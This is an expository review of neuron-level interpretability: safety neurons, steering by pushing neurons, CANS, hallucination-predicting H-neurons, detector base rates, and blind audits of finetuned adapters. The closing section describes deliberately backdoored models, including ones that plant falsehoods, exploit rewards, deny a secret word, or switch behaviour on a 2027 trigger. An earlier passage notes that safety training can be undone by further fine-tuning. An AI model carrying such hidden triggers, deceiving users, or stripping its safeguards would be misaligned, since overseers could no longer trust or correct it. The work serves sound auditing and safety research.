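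A more careful search would test each candidate's effect on refusals and look for neurons that take over when others are missing. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) does both in models that process images and text. It uses a probe to pick about 1,000 candidates, applies mean ablation to each one, and compares the effect on the probability of refusing with the effect of ablating 300 control neurons. It then repeats the search to find backup neurons that a single round would miss.

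### Easy to watch or easy to break

If much of a model's safety depends on a small set of neurons, engineers could use those neurons as a warning system. After each round of further training, they could check whether the neurons still respond as before to a fixed list of harmful requests. Behrouzi and colleagues found that ordinary specialisation, such as for medicine or finance, raised the average rate of unsafe replies from 44.5% to 53.8%. Retraining the neuron clusters they had already found in the original models lowered the rate to 0.8%, so an engineer could keep one list of neurons for a whole family of models.

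The same concentration could make the safeguard fragile, since small interventions can also weaken a model's refusals. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites an earlier finding that freezing the chosen neurons doesn't generally stop someone from undoing a model's safety through further training. Freezing weights worked for Qi and colleagues, but their further training was for ordinary tasks and nobody was trying to make the models unsafe. Behrouzi and colleagues likewise limit their claims to models that people can reach only through prompts.

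Some researchers now try to spread safety across more neurons. *NeuronGuard* (2026) repeatedly finds the neurons that best separate harmful from harmless requests and suppresses them during training, so that the model has to rely on others. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) freezes the original safety neurons and gradually removes them as training continues, which causes new ones to form. It reports that this defeats attacks that depend on safety being concentrated in a few places.

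Spreading safety across more neurons would make a short list of them less useful as a warning system. The listed neurons could change with little effect on refusals, or refusals could weaken without a visible change in those neurons. Even with today's models, engineers have a good reason to test a model again when a safety neuron becomes less active, but they still have to test its replies if they see no change. Yang and colleagues found that DPO's effect was spread thinly over about half of each model, so replies could get worse through thousands of shifts that are each too small to notice.

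## Steering a model by pushing its neurons

Safety training changes a model's behaviour mostly through many small shifts in activation. Steering changes activations directly while the model runs, by as much as the experimenter likes. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website from October 2026, records how Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 MLP neurons was pushed, one at a time.

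Normally the model replies that it is Qwen, a language model developed by Alibaba Cloud. Pushing every neuron once up and once down gave 884,736 replies. In 34,220 of them (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Pushing up neuron 271 in layer 7, for example, made it answer "I am a smallpox virus." Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

### How large the push was

Each push adds a multiple of the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, or subtracts it:

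 new residual stream = old residual stream ± c × output vector

 c = α × r / length of the output vector

Here r is the median length of the residual stream after that layer, measured on the prompt's tokens, and α starts at 1.25. Because we divide by the output vector's length, the push starts at the same size for every neuron in a layer, 1.25 times r.

Suppose the stream has a length of 100 and a neuron's output vector has a length of 0.5. Then c is 1.25 × 100 / 0.5 = 250, and the push has a length of 250 × 0.5 = 125. If the neuron's activation never goes above 10 on real text, the vector it adds there is never longer than 5. The push is at least 25 times as long, which is too big to show what the neuron usually does.

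Such a push also weakens what the model had already computed. If the stream has a length of 100 and the push has a length of 125 at right angles to it, the new stream has a length of √(100² + 125²) ≈ 160. Later layers rescale the stream before reading it, so the original content reaches them at 100/160, or about 62%, of its usual strength. Some methods catalogued in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), such as Angular Steering, rotate the activations instead of adding to them.

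The library therefore tests output vectors as directions, not neurons in their normal role. The experiment doesn't use the gate and up vectors, which determine when a neuron fires, and the same output vector would have the same effect if it didn't belong to a neuron. For some neurons, one of the two pushes also goes in a direction that the model never uses. For example, the "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap found in Llama only subtracts its output vector in practice, so pushing it up would add a vector that Llama itself doesn't add. A test of a neuron's normal role would take c from the neuron's activations on real text, such as the top 3%, where Tigges and colleagues found much of a neuron's influence.

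When a reply was incoherent, the creators tried again with α at 1.0, then 0.75, then 0.5, and kept the coherent reply from the strongest push. They generated 1,891,603 replies in all. Since no push had more than three retries, at least 38% of the pushes at full strength must have produced incoherent text.

The creators list several other limits. They asked the model only one question, and a neuron may have a different effect on other prompts. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the replies, and no person has checked its labels. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when the creators changed only the batch, the group of prompts that the computer processes together. The batch affects tiny rounding errors, which matter only when two possible next words are almost equally likely. Clear personas changed less often. The creators reran 580 of them in three batch layouts, and 536 came out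 the same.

### From a changed answer to a controlled behaviour

Making a model call itself a virus changes an output. To say that someone can control a behaviour by steering, we would want to know four more things:

- whether a stronger push produces more of the behaviour, in a predictable way
- whether the model keeps its other abilities
- whether the effect carries over to prompts unlike the ones used to design the push
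- whether an equally large push in a random direction does the same thing

The library doesn't include pushes in random directions. If random vectors of the same length made Qwen claim a new identity 3% of the time, the neurons' own directions would account for only about 0.9 of the 3.9 percentage points. Most of the personas would then come from disrupting "I am Qwen" and leaving the model to finish "I am" in some other way. Jiang and colleagues ran a control of this kind when they tested random neurons in their vision transformers.

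Researchers could also compare each persona with the words that its neuron's output vector promotes. If the smallpox neuron promotes words about viruses, its persona is unlikely to be a product of general disruption. If most of the 34,220 personas had no such connection, the library would be better evidence of how Qwen behaves when disrupted than of what its neurons do.

We also can't assume that a model responds predictably to a push's strength. Hewitt trained one vector to steer a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards their own task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt designed these vectors to behave this way, so the result doesn't show that neurons' output vectors do the same. It does show that a language model can respond very differently to two pushes together than to either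 alone, so an engineer who combines several neurons has to test the combination. The library keeps only one strength for each push, so we can't tell from it whether a weaker push would produce a milder version of the same persona or a different persona.

### Choosing neurons for what they write

An engineer usually starts with a behaviour to change and has to find neurons that can change it. Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the passages that activate each neuron most, its automatic description and its J-lens readings. They used the neurons' output vectors as steering vectors, and report that these steer open models about as well as trained methods do.

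The main advantage of steering with neurons is that it requires no labelled examples. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), a common method for making a steering vector, requires a set of questions with two answers each, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. For a tendency to prefer immediate rewards, one answer would take a small reward now and the other would wait for a larger one. The researcher runs the model on each question with each answer, records the activations at one layer, and averages the differences between the paired answers. An engineer who already has descriptions of a model's neurons can skip these steps, which is especially useful for behaviours with few known examples.

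Matching trained methods is more impressive if those methods work well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses CAA to study why steering vectors work poorly for some behaviours. Hewitt cites evidence that vectors trained by gradient descent, the procedure used to train the model itself, steer better than averaged ones and harm the quality of the text less. So matching an averaged vector is an easier test for an output vector than matching one trained specifically for the task.

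The choice of layer matters too, because a model can represent a concept at a layer where steering doesn't work. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports this for five families of factual concepts in Gemma-2-2B. At layer 15, a nonlinear probe could detect all five, but steering with averaged vectors had no effect. The concepts weren't yet aligned with the matrix that turns the residual stream into next-token scores. Steering worked only at late layers, such as layer 22. A neuron that reliably detects a concept in the middle of a model may therefore be useful for monitoring that concept but a poor choice for steering.

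Features with similar labels can also have very different effects. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of three to five learned features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when they reversed its activity. For "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features seemed to be about blue, but one of them wasn't specific to blue. The researchers studied features rather than neurons, and they picked these groups because they were confusing, so we can't tell how common the problem is. Still, an engineer who finds five "blue" neurons should test each of them before relying on any.

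### Asking the model instead

A much simpler way to make Qwen say that it is a smallpox virus is to ask it to play one. Any steering method should be compared with prompting, and many do badly in that comparison. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built AxBench, a benchmark that compares methods for steering models and detecting concepts inside them, and tried it on Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Prompting steered better than every other method, and fine-tuning came second. Sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines.

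The low ranking of sparse autoencoders led to a reply, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*. Even if the reply is right that they beat simple methods of steering from the inside, they may not beat a prompt.

AxBench is only indirect evidence about neurons, since it focused on learned features, probes and trained vectors. But if neurons steer about as well as trained vectors, and trained vectors steer less well than prompts, then neurons should also steer less well than prompts, at least on tasks like AxBench's. Shone and Dunlap's result is therefore consistent with AxBench's, because neurons can be as good as other internal methods without being the best choice for an engineer who only wants a different style or topic.

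Steering is more clearly useful when the engineer can't rely on the prompt. A user might get the model to ignore an instruction by arguing with it, but can't undo a change to the model's weights that way. This makes safety the most promising use, and also the one where tests need to include people trying to defeat the change.

### Adjusting every neuron a little

The strongest numbers for steering with neurons come from a method that doesn't look for a few special ones. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, which stands for Capability-Preserving Neuron Steering, gave every MLP neuron in a model its own multiplier. A multiplier of 1 leaves a neuron's activation alone and 1.5 raises it by half. They set the multipliers like this:

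1. They collected replies from the unmodified model and marked the words to make more or less likely. For safety, these were the first words that signalled refusal in each of 256 replies, such as "not ethical", wherever in the reply they came. For toxicity, they marked the abusive words in 500 replies, and for truthfulness, the answers in 133 true replies from Llama and 108 from Qwen.
2. For each neuron, they estimated g, the benefit of raising its multiplier slightly. This is the neuron's activation times its gradient, much as in the attribution methods for tracing an answer.
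3. They had the model continue ordinary passages from Wikipedia, and estimated F, how much a change in the neuron's multiplier would disturb those continuations.
4. They combined the two:

 multiplier = 1 + k × g / (F + λ)

The constant λ prevents huge changes to neurons with a tiny F, and k depends on a limit on the total disturbance. For safety and toxicity, the team also kept every multiplier between 0.25 and 1.75. Scaling a neuron's activation has the same effect as scaling its output vector, so they wrote the multipliers into the weights, and the edited model takes no more compute to run.

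Suppose neurons A and B both have a g of 2, so they are equally good at producing refusals, but F + λ is 1 for A and 10 for B. If k is 0.25, the multipliers are 1.5 for A and 1.05 for B. The estimated benefit is 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.1. The estimated disturbance is half the sum of (F + λ) × change², or about 0.14. Scaling both neurons equally for the same disturbance would mean multipliers of about 1.16 and a benefit of 0.63. The formula gives a larger benefit because it mostly changes A, which matters less for ordinary text.

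The table shows each method at its strongest, except fine-tuning, which stopped at a chosen checkpoint. Each cell gives the share of bad outcomes, followed by the change in general ability in percentage points. The "gradient only" method scales a selected group of neurons equally, without using F.

| Task and model | Unmodified | CAA | Fine-tuning | Gradient only | CANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
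| Harmful requests, Llama 3 8B | 14.0% | 14.8% (−8.6) | 2.8% (−3.8) | 1.3% (−8.6) | 1.0% (−3.6) |
| Harmful requests, Qwen3-4B | 15.5% | 14.0% (−9.4) | 8.0% (−0.4) | 1.5% (−2.9) | 1.8% (−1.1) |
| Toxic text, Llama 2 7B | 37.3% | 34.5% (−1.1) | 17.8% (−1.8) | 17.0% (−0.3) | 16.5% (+1.4) |
| Toxic text, Qwen3-4B | 19.2% | 19.5% (+0.6) | 4.5% (−0.6) | 4.3% (−1.7) | 1.0% (+0.5) |
| False answers, Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 14.8% (−2.5) | 12.0% (−1.5) | 3.3% (−4.3) | 0.8% (−0.1) |
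| False answers, Qwen3-4B | 32.5% | 31.0% (+0.2) | 28.8% (−1.3) | 30.0% (−0.4) | 29.8% (+0.1) |

The comparison with "gradient only" is the most informative for neuron-level work. Scaling a selected group often changed the behaviour about as much as CANS did, but usually did more damage elsewhere. The main benefit of adjusting every neuron separately, as CANS does, is therefore fewer side effects. This fits the case against neurons better than the hope of one neuron per behaviour, because CANS treats every neuron as having other functions and limits the harm to them.

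CANS also doesn't require anyone to know what a neuron means. Its success shows that neurons are useful places to intervene, but not whether their descriptions are right.

### Does CANS amount to control?

There is good evidence that larger changes to neurons usually have larger effects. When Qwen was given harmful requests, raising the budget from about 0.021 to 1.67 cut successful attacks from 10.0% to 1.8% and lowered general ability by 0.7 points. The budget limits the squares of the changes, so a budget 80 times as large allows changes about nine times as large. Wu, Xie and colleagues also halved the activations of 8,000 neurons at a time, and nearly all of their estimates were within 20% of the measured effects. The effects of moderate changes were therefore close to what simple addition predicts, although addition can fail, as it did with Hewitt's vectors. However, a larger budget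 didn't keep reducing Qwen's false answers.

The other methods often failed because of their side effects. AurA, an earlier method that weakens neurons associated with toxic text, reduced successful attacks on Llama 3 to zero when the team used it for safety, but it also cut the model's general ability from 68.9% to 12.3%. Leaving a model barely able to answer anything prevents it from fulfilling harmful requests, but doesn't give the engineer control over its behavior.

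CANS did far better, but the tests don't measure whether the model has started refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, which is the obvious risk of making refusal words more likely everywhere. General ability here is the average score on three tests, which cover following instructions, reasoning and knowledge. They contain 1,651 questions in total, so gains or losses of a point or less could be chance.

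For safety, the training prompts and test requests came from different collections, so the effect carries over to some new prompts. But none of the test requests used jailbreaks, so the results don't show whether steering resists them better than prompting does, which would be its most important advantage. For toxicity and truthfulness, the test prompts were new but came from the same collections as the training prompts. The same classifier also labelled toxic text in both training and testing, and the same model rated truthfulness in both, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding what these particular models flag.

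The team didn't compare CANS with prompting, and the way they compared it with fine-tuning favours CANS. They stopped fine-tuning as soon as either the model's general ability or its rate of bad outcomes fell below that of CANS. On toxic text, CANS had raised Llama 2's ability score above the unmodified model's, so fine-tuning would be stopped unless it raised the score too. It was stopped at the first checkpoint, after three passes through the data, when toxic text was already down to 17.8%, against 16.5% for CANS. More training might have closed that gap while reducing ability somewhat. In the safety comparison, the fine-tuned models also learned only from the marked refusal phrases, not from the whole replies.

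The most striking result is the fall in Llama 3.1's false answers from 17.8% to 0.8%, but it may not mean the model became more accurate. The score measures whether an answer is true, and the team's examples of true answers to promote include "I don't know." A model that gave this reply to every question would never give a false answer. Its knowledge score could stay the same, because that test is multiple-choice and doesn't offer "I don't know" as an option. To find out whether CANS made Llama more accurate or only more evasive, someone would have to count how many of its replies answer the question.

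## Predicting false answers and harmful text from neuron activity

Detection is easier than steering because a detector doesn't have to change the model's behaviour. It only has to flag replies that are probably false or passages that are probably harmful. A neuron can do this well even if it has no effect on the model's behaviour. It can also respond to other things, as long as those rarely appear in the text that the engineer monitors.

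### A few neurons that predict false answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that fewer than one in 1,000 of a model's neurons are enough to predict when it will hallucinate. The team, at Tsinghua University, found these "H-neurons" as follows:

1. They asked each model general-knowledge questions from a dataset called TriviaQA, ten times each. They kept 1,000 cases in which the model was right every time and 1,000 in which it was wrong every time without admitting that it didn't know.
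2. GPT-4o marked the words in each reply that gave the actual answer, such as "Paris" in "The answer is Paris".
3. They measured each neuron's share of its MLP block's output, averaged over the answer words and, separately, over the other words:

 contribution = length of (activation × output vector) / length of the block's output

4. They trained a linear classifier to tell the answer words of false replies from everything else. An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushed most neurons' weights to zero. The H-neurons are the ones that kept a positive weight, meaning that a larger contribution makes the classifier more likely to predict a false answer.

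In Llama 3.1 8B, this left about nine of the 458,752 neurons. The contribution doesn't depend on the sign of the activation, so a neuron has the same contribution at −4 as at 4.

The team then tested the classifiers on single replies to new questions, with equal numbers of true and false replies, so guessing would score 50%. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, NQ-Open contains questions from the web, and the last column covers questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up medicine. The figures in brackets are for classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

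| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4% (61.7%) | 71.5% (56.1%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0% (61.1%) | 71.3% (56.8%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% (62.0%) | 70.7% (59.7%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 68.6% (58.5%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
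| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 63.3% (53.0%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 67.2% (58.9%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

The classifiers were trained only on trivia, so their results on biomedical questions are impressive. Their results on questions about invented things are harder to interpret. The right response to a question about a medicine that doesn't exist is to decline to answer, so a classifier could do well only by telling answers from refusals. That may be why even classifiers using random neurons reached 80.9% in Mistral 7B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier using H-neurons did worse than guessing.

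Random neurons are also a weak baseline. Nine neurons picked at random from 458,752 will rarely include a useful one, so beating them shows that the search found some useful neurons, but not that neurons are a good way to detect false answers. A probe on the whole residual stream would be a stronger baseline, as would the probability the model assigns to its answer.

It's also unclear what the H-neurons respond to. A model that is wrong ten times out of ten has usually never learned the fact, so the classifier may have found neurons that respond to unfamiliar subjects rather than to false answers. Testing it on popular misconceptions, where the subject is familiar but the answer is still false, would help to separate the two.

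### Turning the neurons up

Gao and colleagues propose that H-neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they seem to want at the expense of truth or safety. To test this, they multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured four kinds of compliance:

- answering a question with a false premise, such as one about cats' feathers
- adopting false claims from a passage in the prompt
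- dropping a correct answer when the user says "I don't think that's right"
- following harmful instructions wrapped in a jailbreak

Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of the factor, tripling the activations raises compliance by only five or six points. The rise wasn't always steady. For example, Gemma 3 4B at first became more willing to drop correct answers as the factor increased, then less willing.

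The link to over-compliance is interesting but not well established. Gao and colleagues don't describe scaling random neurons for comparison, and slight damage to a model might also make it miss false premises and abandon correct answers. In the test with false passages, they also count as compliance the same answers that the benchmark scores as accurate. A user who asks what a document says usually wants the model to follow the document.

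They also argue that H-neurons arise in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and not in the later training that turns it into an assistant. They applied the same classifiers to the base versions of the six models, which have only been pretrained. The AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random false answer above a random true one, was well above 50% for every model on all three datasets of real questions, and above 86% for the Mistral models on TriviaQA. In most of the models, later training also changed the H-neurons' weights less than the average neuron's.

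This is good evidence that the predictive signal exists before a model is trained as an assistant. But the team tested the base models only for detection, so the results don't show that over-compliance also starts in pretraining.

### What a replication found

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the detection and suppression experiments on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. They report that detection not only replicates but beats the original gaps on two datasets. However, they measured AUROC above 50%, while the original gaps are differences in accuracy between H-neurons and random neurons. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false answers caught and the share of true answers let through, allows a fairer comparison. These are the results for Gemma 3 4B when the classifier learned only from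 TriviaQA:

| Test questions | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.9% | 71.2% |
| NQ-Open | 70.7% | 65.3% |
| BioASQ | 71.0% | 78.1% |

The two teams labelled replies differently, so the small differences don't mean much, and detection clearly still worked. But it depended on the training data. A classifier trained on BioASQ had a balanced accuracy of 50.2% on TriviaQA, no better than guessing. Its AUROC there was 62.6%, so some of the signal had carried over, but the cut-off for flagging a reply had not.

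The evidence that H-neurons affect the answers is much weaker. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly. The random neurons came from the same layers as the H-neurons.

| Model and questions | Normal | H-neurons at zero | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

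Cavus and colleagues conclude that suppressing H-neurons has a real effect that suppressing random neurons doesn't reproduce. But their significance test compared suppressing H-neurons with leaving the model unchanged, not with suppressing random neurons. In MedGemma, suppressing random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as suppressing H-neurons did, though in the opposite direction.

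Suppression also made both models slightly less accurate, so it didn't fix them. The lower accuracy doesn't rule out the original theory, because a model that guesses less will lose some lucky guesses. The researchers counted refusals as wrong answers, so we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the model had become more cautious or just worse. The same problem applies to the much larger drop in false answers that CANS achieved by adjusting every neuron.

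Their other main finding is that the H-neurons aren't unique. Of the 22 that they examined in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 (positive or negative) with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. An L1 penalty makes this likely. Suppose neurons A and B always make the same contribution, and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 on them:

| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty (sum of sizes) | L2 penalty (sum of squares) |
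|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

All three options predict equally well. The L2 penalty is lowest when the weight is shared, but the L1 penalty is the same for all three, so tiny differences in the training data can decide which neuron is selected. When Cavus and colleagues switched to L2, at most a quarter of the H-neurons remained top-ranked. Resampling the training data also changed the list considerably, and no neuron was selected on all three datasets.

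This hardly matters for a detector, since A and B would flag the same outputs, but it matters a great deal for removing the behaviour, because switching off A leaves B active. One neuron, number 4146 in layer 16, did appear in both Gemma and MedGemma, and for both trivia and biomedical questions. Nobody has yet reported what happens when only that neuron is switched off.

### Why a predictor need not be a cause

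Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 100 of them about obscure people. It gets 80 of those 100 wrong (80%), but only 45 of the other 900 (5%). A neuron that fires on obscure names would then be an excellent warning sign of a false answer. But if the neuron only helps the model spell rare names, switching it off won't prevent any false answers, because the errors come from missing knowledge. A neuron can even work against the behaviour it predicts. For example, a neuron that fires on insults may be helping to prevent them.

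Morcos, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind found a version of this problem in image classifiers. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), they reported that a neuron's class selectivity, which is how strongly it prefers one category of image to the others, was a poor predictor of its importance to the task. A neuron that responds almost only to one breed of dog, and so looks like the network's detector for that breed, may matter no more to the network than a neuron with no clear preference. Networks that depended less on individual neurons also performed better on new images.

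Later work complicated this but did not reverse it. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) cites two replications, but also a 2018 finding by Zhou and colleagues that removing selective neurons can lower accuracy on some categories and raise it on others, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. Overall accuracy can hide damage to one category even when no others improve, just as a small rise in average loss can hide serious damage to a few tokens.

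Removing neurons one at a time can also mislead because, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out, several neurons may do the same job. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study in which removing many neurons together suggested that selectivity was mildly helpful. So Morcos and colleagues' result shows that an engineer can't infer a neuron's importance from how clearly it responds to something, but not that selective neurons do nothing.

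### Detecting harm without labelled examples

H-neurons require thousands of labelled replies. Shone and Dunlap built detectors without any, choosing neurons for harmful text the same way they chose neurons for steering. They report that these detectors generally beat keyword search and similarity search, which looks for passages that resemble a description or example. The detectors usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

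Monitoring neurons is most useful when a new kind of harm appears and there are no examples to train a classifier on. Suppose a company learns of a new type of fraud. Keyword filters will miss criminals who avoid the obvious words, but if the model already has neurons for the tactics involved, such as false urgency or impersonating a bank, the company can start monitoring those neurons the same day. For spam or ordinary abuse, where labelled examples are plentiful, a trained classifier is usually better.

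Even a detector built without labels needs some labeled examples for testing. The company can measure false alarms on ordinary text, which it has plenty of, but it needs real cases of fraud to measure how many the detector misses. If the detector catches 18 out of 20 cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

The company could also ask a language model to read every message, which requires no labels either. Using neurons would take much less computation if the company's own model is already processing the messages, because recording their activations adds almost no work.

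A detector trained on labelled examples can also predict whether a reply will be harmful before the model starts writing it. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), a version of Chen and colleagues' work on safety neurons, describes a detector that does this using those neurons. The top safety neurons seemed to promote closing brackets and words for food, so this is another case where neurons can be useful for prediction without having a meaning that anyone can read.

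### When most alarms are false

A detector that looks accurate in a balanced test can be frustrating to use on real traffic. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful passages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The table shows these rates applied to 10,000 passages.

| Share of passages that are harmful | Harmful passages caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
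| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but when only 1% of the text is harmful, about 85% of its alarms are false. Catching every harmful passage would raise the share of correct alarms only from 15% to 17%, while flagging 1% of harmless passages instead of 5% would raise it to 48%. A neuron's other uses can therefore cause most of a detector's alarms when harmful text is this rare, even if those uses come up in only one harmless passage in 20.

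The same applies to H-neurons. Suppose the classifier for Gemma 3 4B catches 77% of false answers and wrongly flags 23% of true ones, roughly in line with its accuracy on trivia. If one answer in ten is false, only about 27% of the answers it flags will be false, so blocking all of them would be a mistake.

Such a detector can still be useful as a first filter. If 1% of 10,000 passages are harmful, it flags 585 passages, including 90 of the 100 harmful ones, and a slower model or a person can then check those. The ten harmful passages it misses never reach the second check.

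### Simple probes against learned features

Engineers who have labelled data can train a probe directly on the residual stream instead of on neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on SAE features with probes on ordinary activations in 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or spotting whether one sentence follows logically from another.

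They tested whether features would help someone who already had good alternatives. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, first from five standard methods and then from the same five plus SAE probes. They measured the chosen method on separate test data, so the final scores could not influence the choice. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average result.

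Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average with as few as two training examples, with one class as rare as 5%, or with up to half of the examples mislabelled. Features might have been expected to help more with such poor data, since a probe that starts from meaningful units has less to learn. SAE probes also often did worse when the test text differed from the training text, for example because it was in another language.

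Features may still help in some cases despite this result. Kantamneni and colleagues mention earlier positive findings, including work in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, where researchers tried using features to classify prompts about dangerous biology. But Kantamneni's team could match several apparent advantages of SAEs, such as spotting mislabelled data, by improving the simpler methods.

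The study didn't test MLP neurons, so it can't rank them against features. It does suggest that a simple probe is a sensible default once even a few labels are available. We don't yet know how many labels a probe needs before it outperforms neurons chosen without labels. A company facing a new kind of harm would want to know this.

Goodfire's researchers have made some of the strongest claims for neurons, yet they used probes when they needed a detector for a specific fault. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect reward hacking while a model is working. Reward hacking means earning a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Probes could be trained to detect it because people already knew about it and could collect examples. An auditor who suspects that a finetuned model has a hidden behaviour, but doesn't know what it is, has no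 examples to train a probe on.

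## Auditing models for hidden behaviour, and what an audit can assure

An auditor has to search for a model's hidden behaviour without knowing what it is, but grading the search requires knowing. Researchers therefore practise on models that have been deliberately trained to have hidden behaviours. In an early exercise, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it blind. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap ran a blind audit with far more models and an AI as the auditor.

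### Sixty-eight adapters and three sets of tools

They used 68 LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model. According to 凤凰网, 63 came from public sources and Shone and Dunlap trained the other five. Fifty-eight had a hidden behaviour, such as repeating a planted falsehood, exploiting a reward or assuming the user's gender. Some played a version of the party game Taboo, in which they gave hints about a secret word but never said it, and denied it even when the user guessed right. The other ten adapters had no hidden behaviour.

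Claude Opus 5.5 audited the 58 models. For each model, it received a folder and no information about the training. It audited each model three times with each of three sets of tools, for a total of 174 audits per set.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate | Successful audits | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% | about 70 | about 104 |
| Outputs, plus pushes along the main directions of the finetuning | 61% | about 106 | about 68 |
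| Outputs, pushes and neuron readings | 75% | about 130 | about 44 |

The success rate nearly doubled, but most of the gain came from the pushes. The neuron readings added 14 points, or about 24 audits, which is roughly a third of the audits the auditor got wrong without them. The auditor with neuron readings did better on 31 of the 68 models and worse on only one, apparently compared with the auditor that saw only outputs.

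An auditor with an extra tool also has more to look at and more chances to guess correctly. An experiment could separate this effect from the value of the neurons by shuffling the descriptions, so that each neuron carries another neuron's label. If the success rate stayed near 75%, the labels would explain little of it.

Claude Opus 5.5 also scored each audit against a description of what the audited model had learned. Scoring with an answer key is much easier than auditing, which reduces the concern about circularity. But the judge may be generous to vague answers that it would have written itself. Having people check a sample of the verdicts would show how often that happened.

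### Finding a trigger that nobody typed

One model's hidden behaviour was to talk about Israeli food, but only once the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared. The auditor with neuron readings still identified it in all three audits.

This is possible because the adapter's weights are there whether or not the trigger is. A LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices, B and A. A standard technique called singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites that change as a sum, with the largest term first:

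 new weights = old weights + BA

 BA = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one direction, v, and adds another, u, with strength s. Suppose v₁ represents the year 2027, u₁ represents Israeli food, and s₁ is 6. If a prompt that mentions 2027 has a dot product of 1 with v₁, the adapter adds 6u₁. On other prompts, the dot product is close to zero, so the adapter adds almost nothing. But an auditor can add 6u₁ by hand, and the model will start talking about food even if the prompt doesn't mention 2027.

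A push of this kind can expose the behaviour without exposing its trigger. To find the trigger, the auditor has to work out what v₁ means, and labelled neurons can help. Shone and Dunlap build auditing methods that work from the weights, by comparing each neuron in the finetuned model with the same neuron in the base model. As a simplified example, suppose finetuning changes the gate vector of a neuron described as "Middle Eastern cooking", and the change points the same way as the output vector of an earlier neuron described as "years in the late 2020s". The cooking neuron will now fire more easily when the year neuron is active. An auditor could discover this by reading the two labels and taking the dot product of the change and the output vector, without running the model on a prompt about 2027.

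The labels describe the base model, so this works only if the neurons keep their functions after finetuning. Shone and Dunlap found that finetuning does reuse neurons whose functions pretraining had already set. That makes sense for a small adapter, because changing when an existing "cooking" neuron fires takes a much smaller adjustment than building a new one. Lee and colleagues had seen the same pattern in GPT-2, where safety training left the output vectors of the toxic neurons almost unchanged.

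Anthropic compares this work, known as model diffing, to the tools that show programmers which 50 lines of a million have changed. The comparison works best when the change is small. Training against toxic text spread its effect across so many neurons that a list of the most changed ones would have left out most of it. If training goes on long enough to give neurons new functions, their old labels will also be wrong.

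### What happened on the clean models

An auditor that reported a hidden behaviour in every model could score well on the 58 but would be useless in practice. The ten clean adapters are meant to detect this problem, but 凤凰网 gives no false-alarm rate for them.

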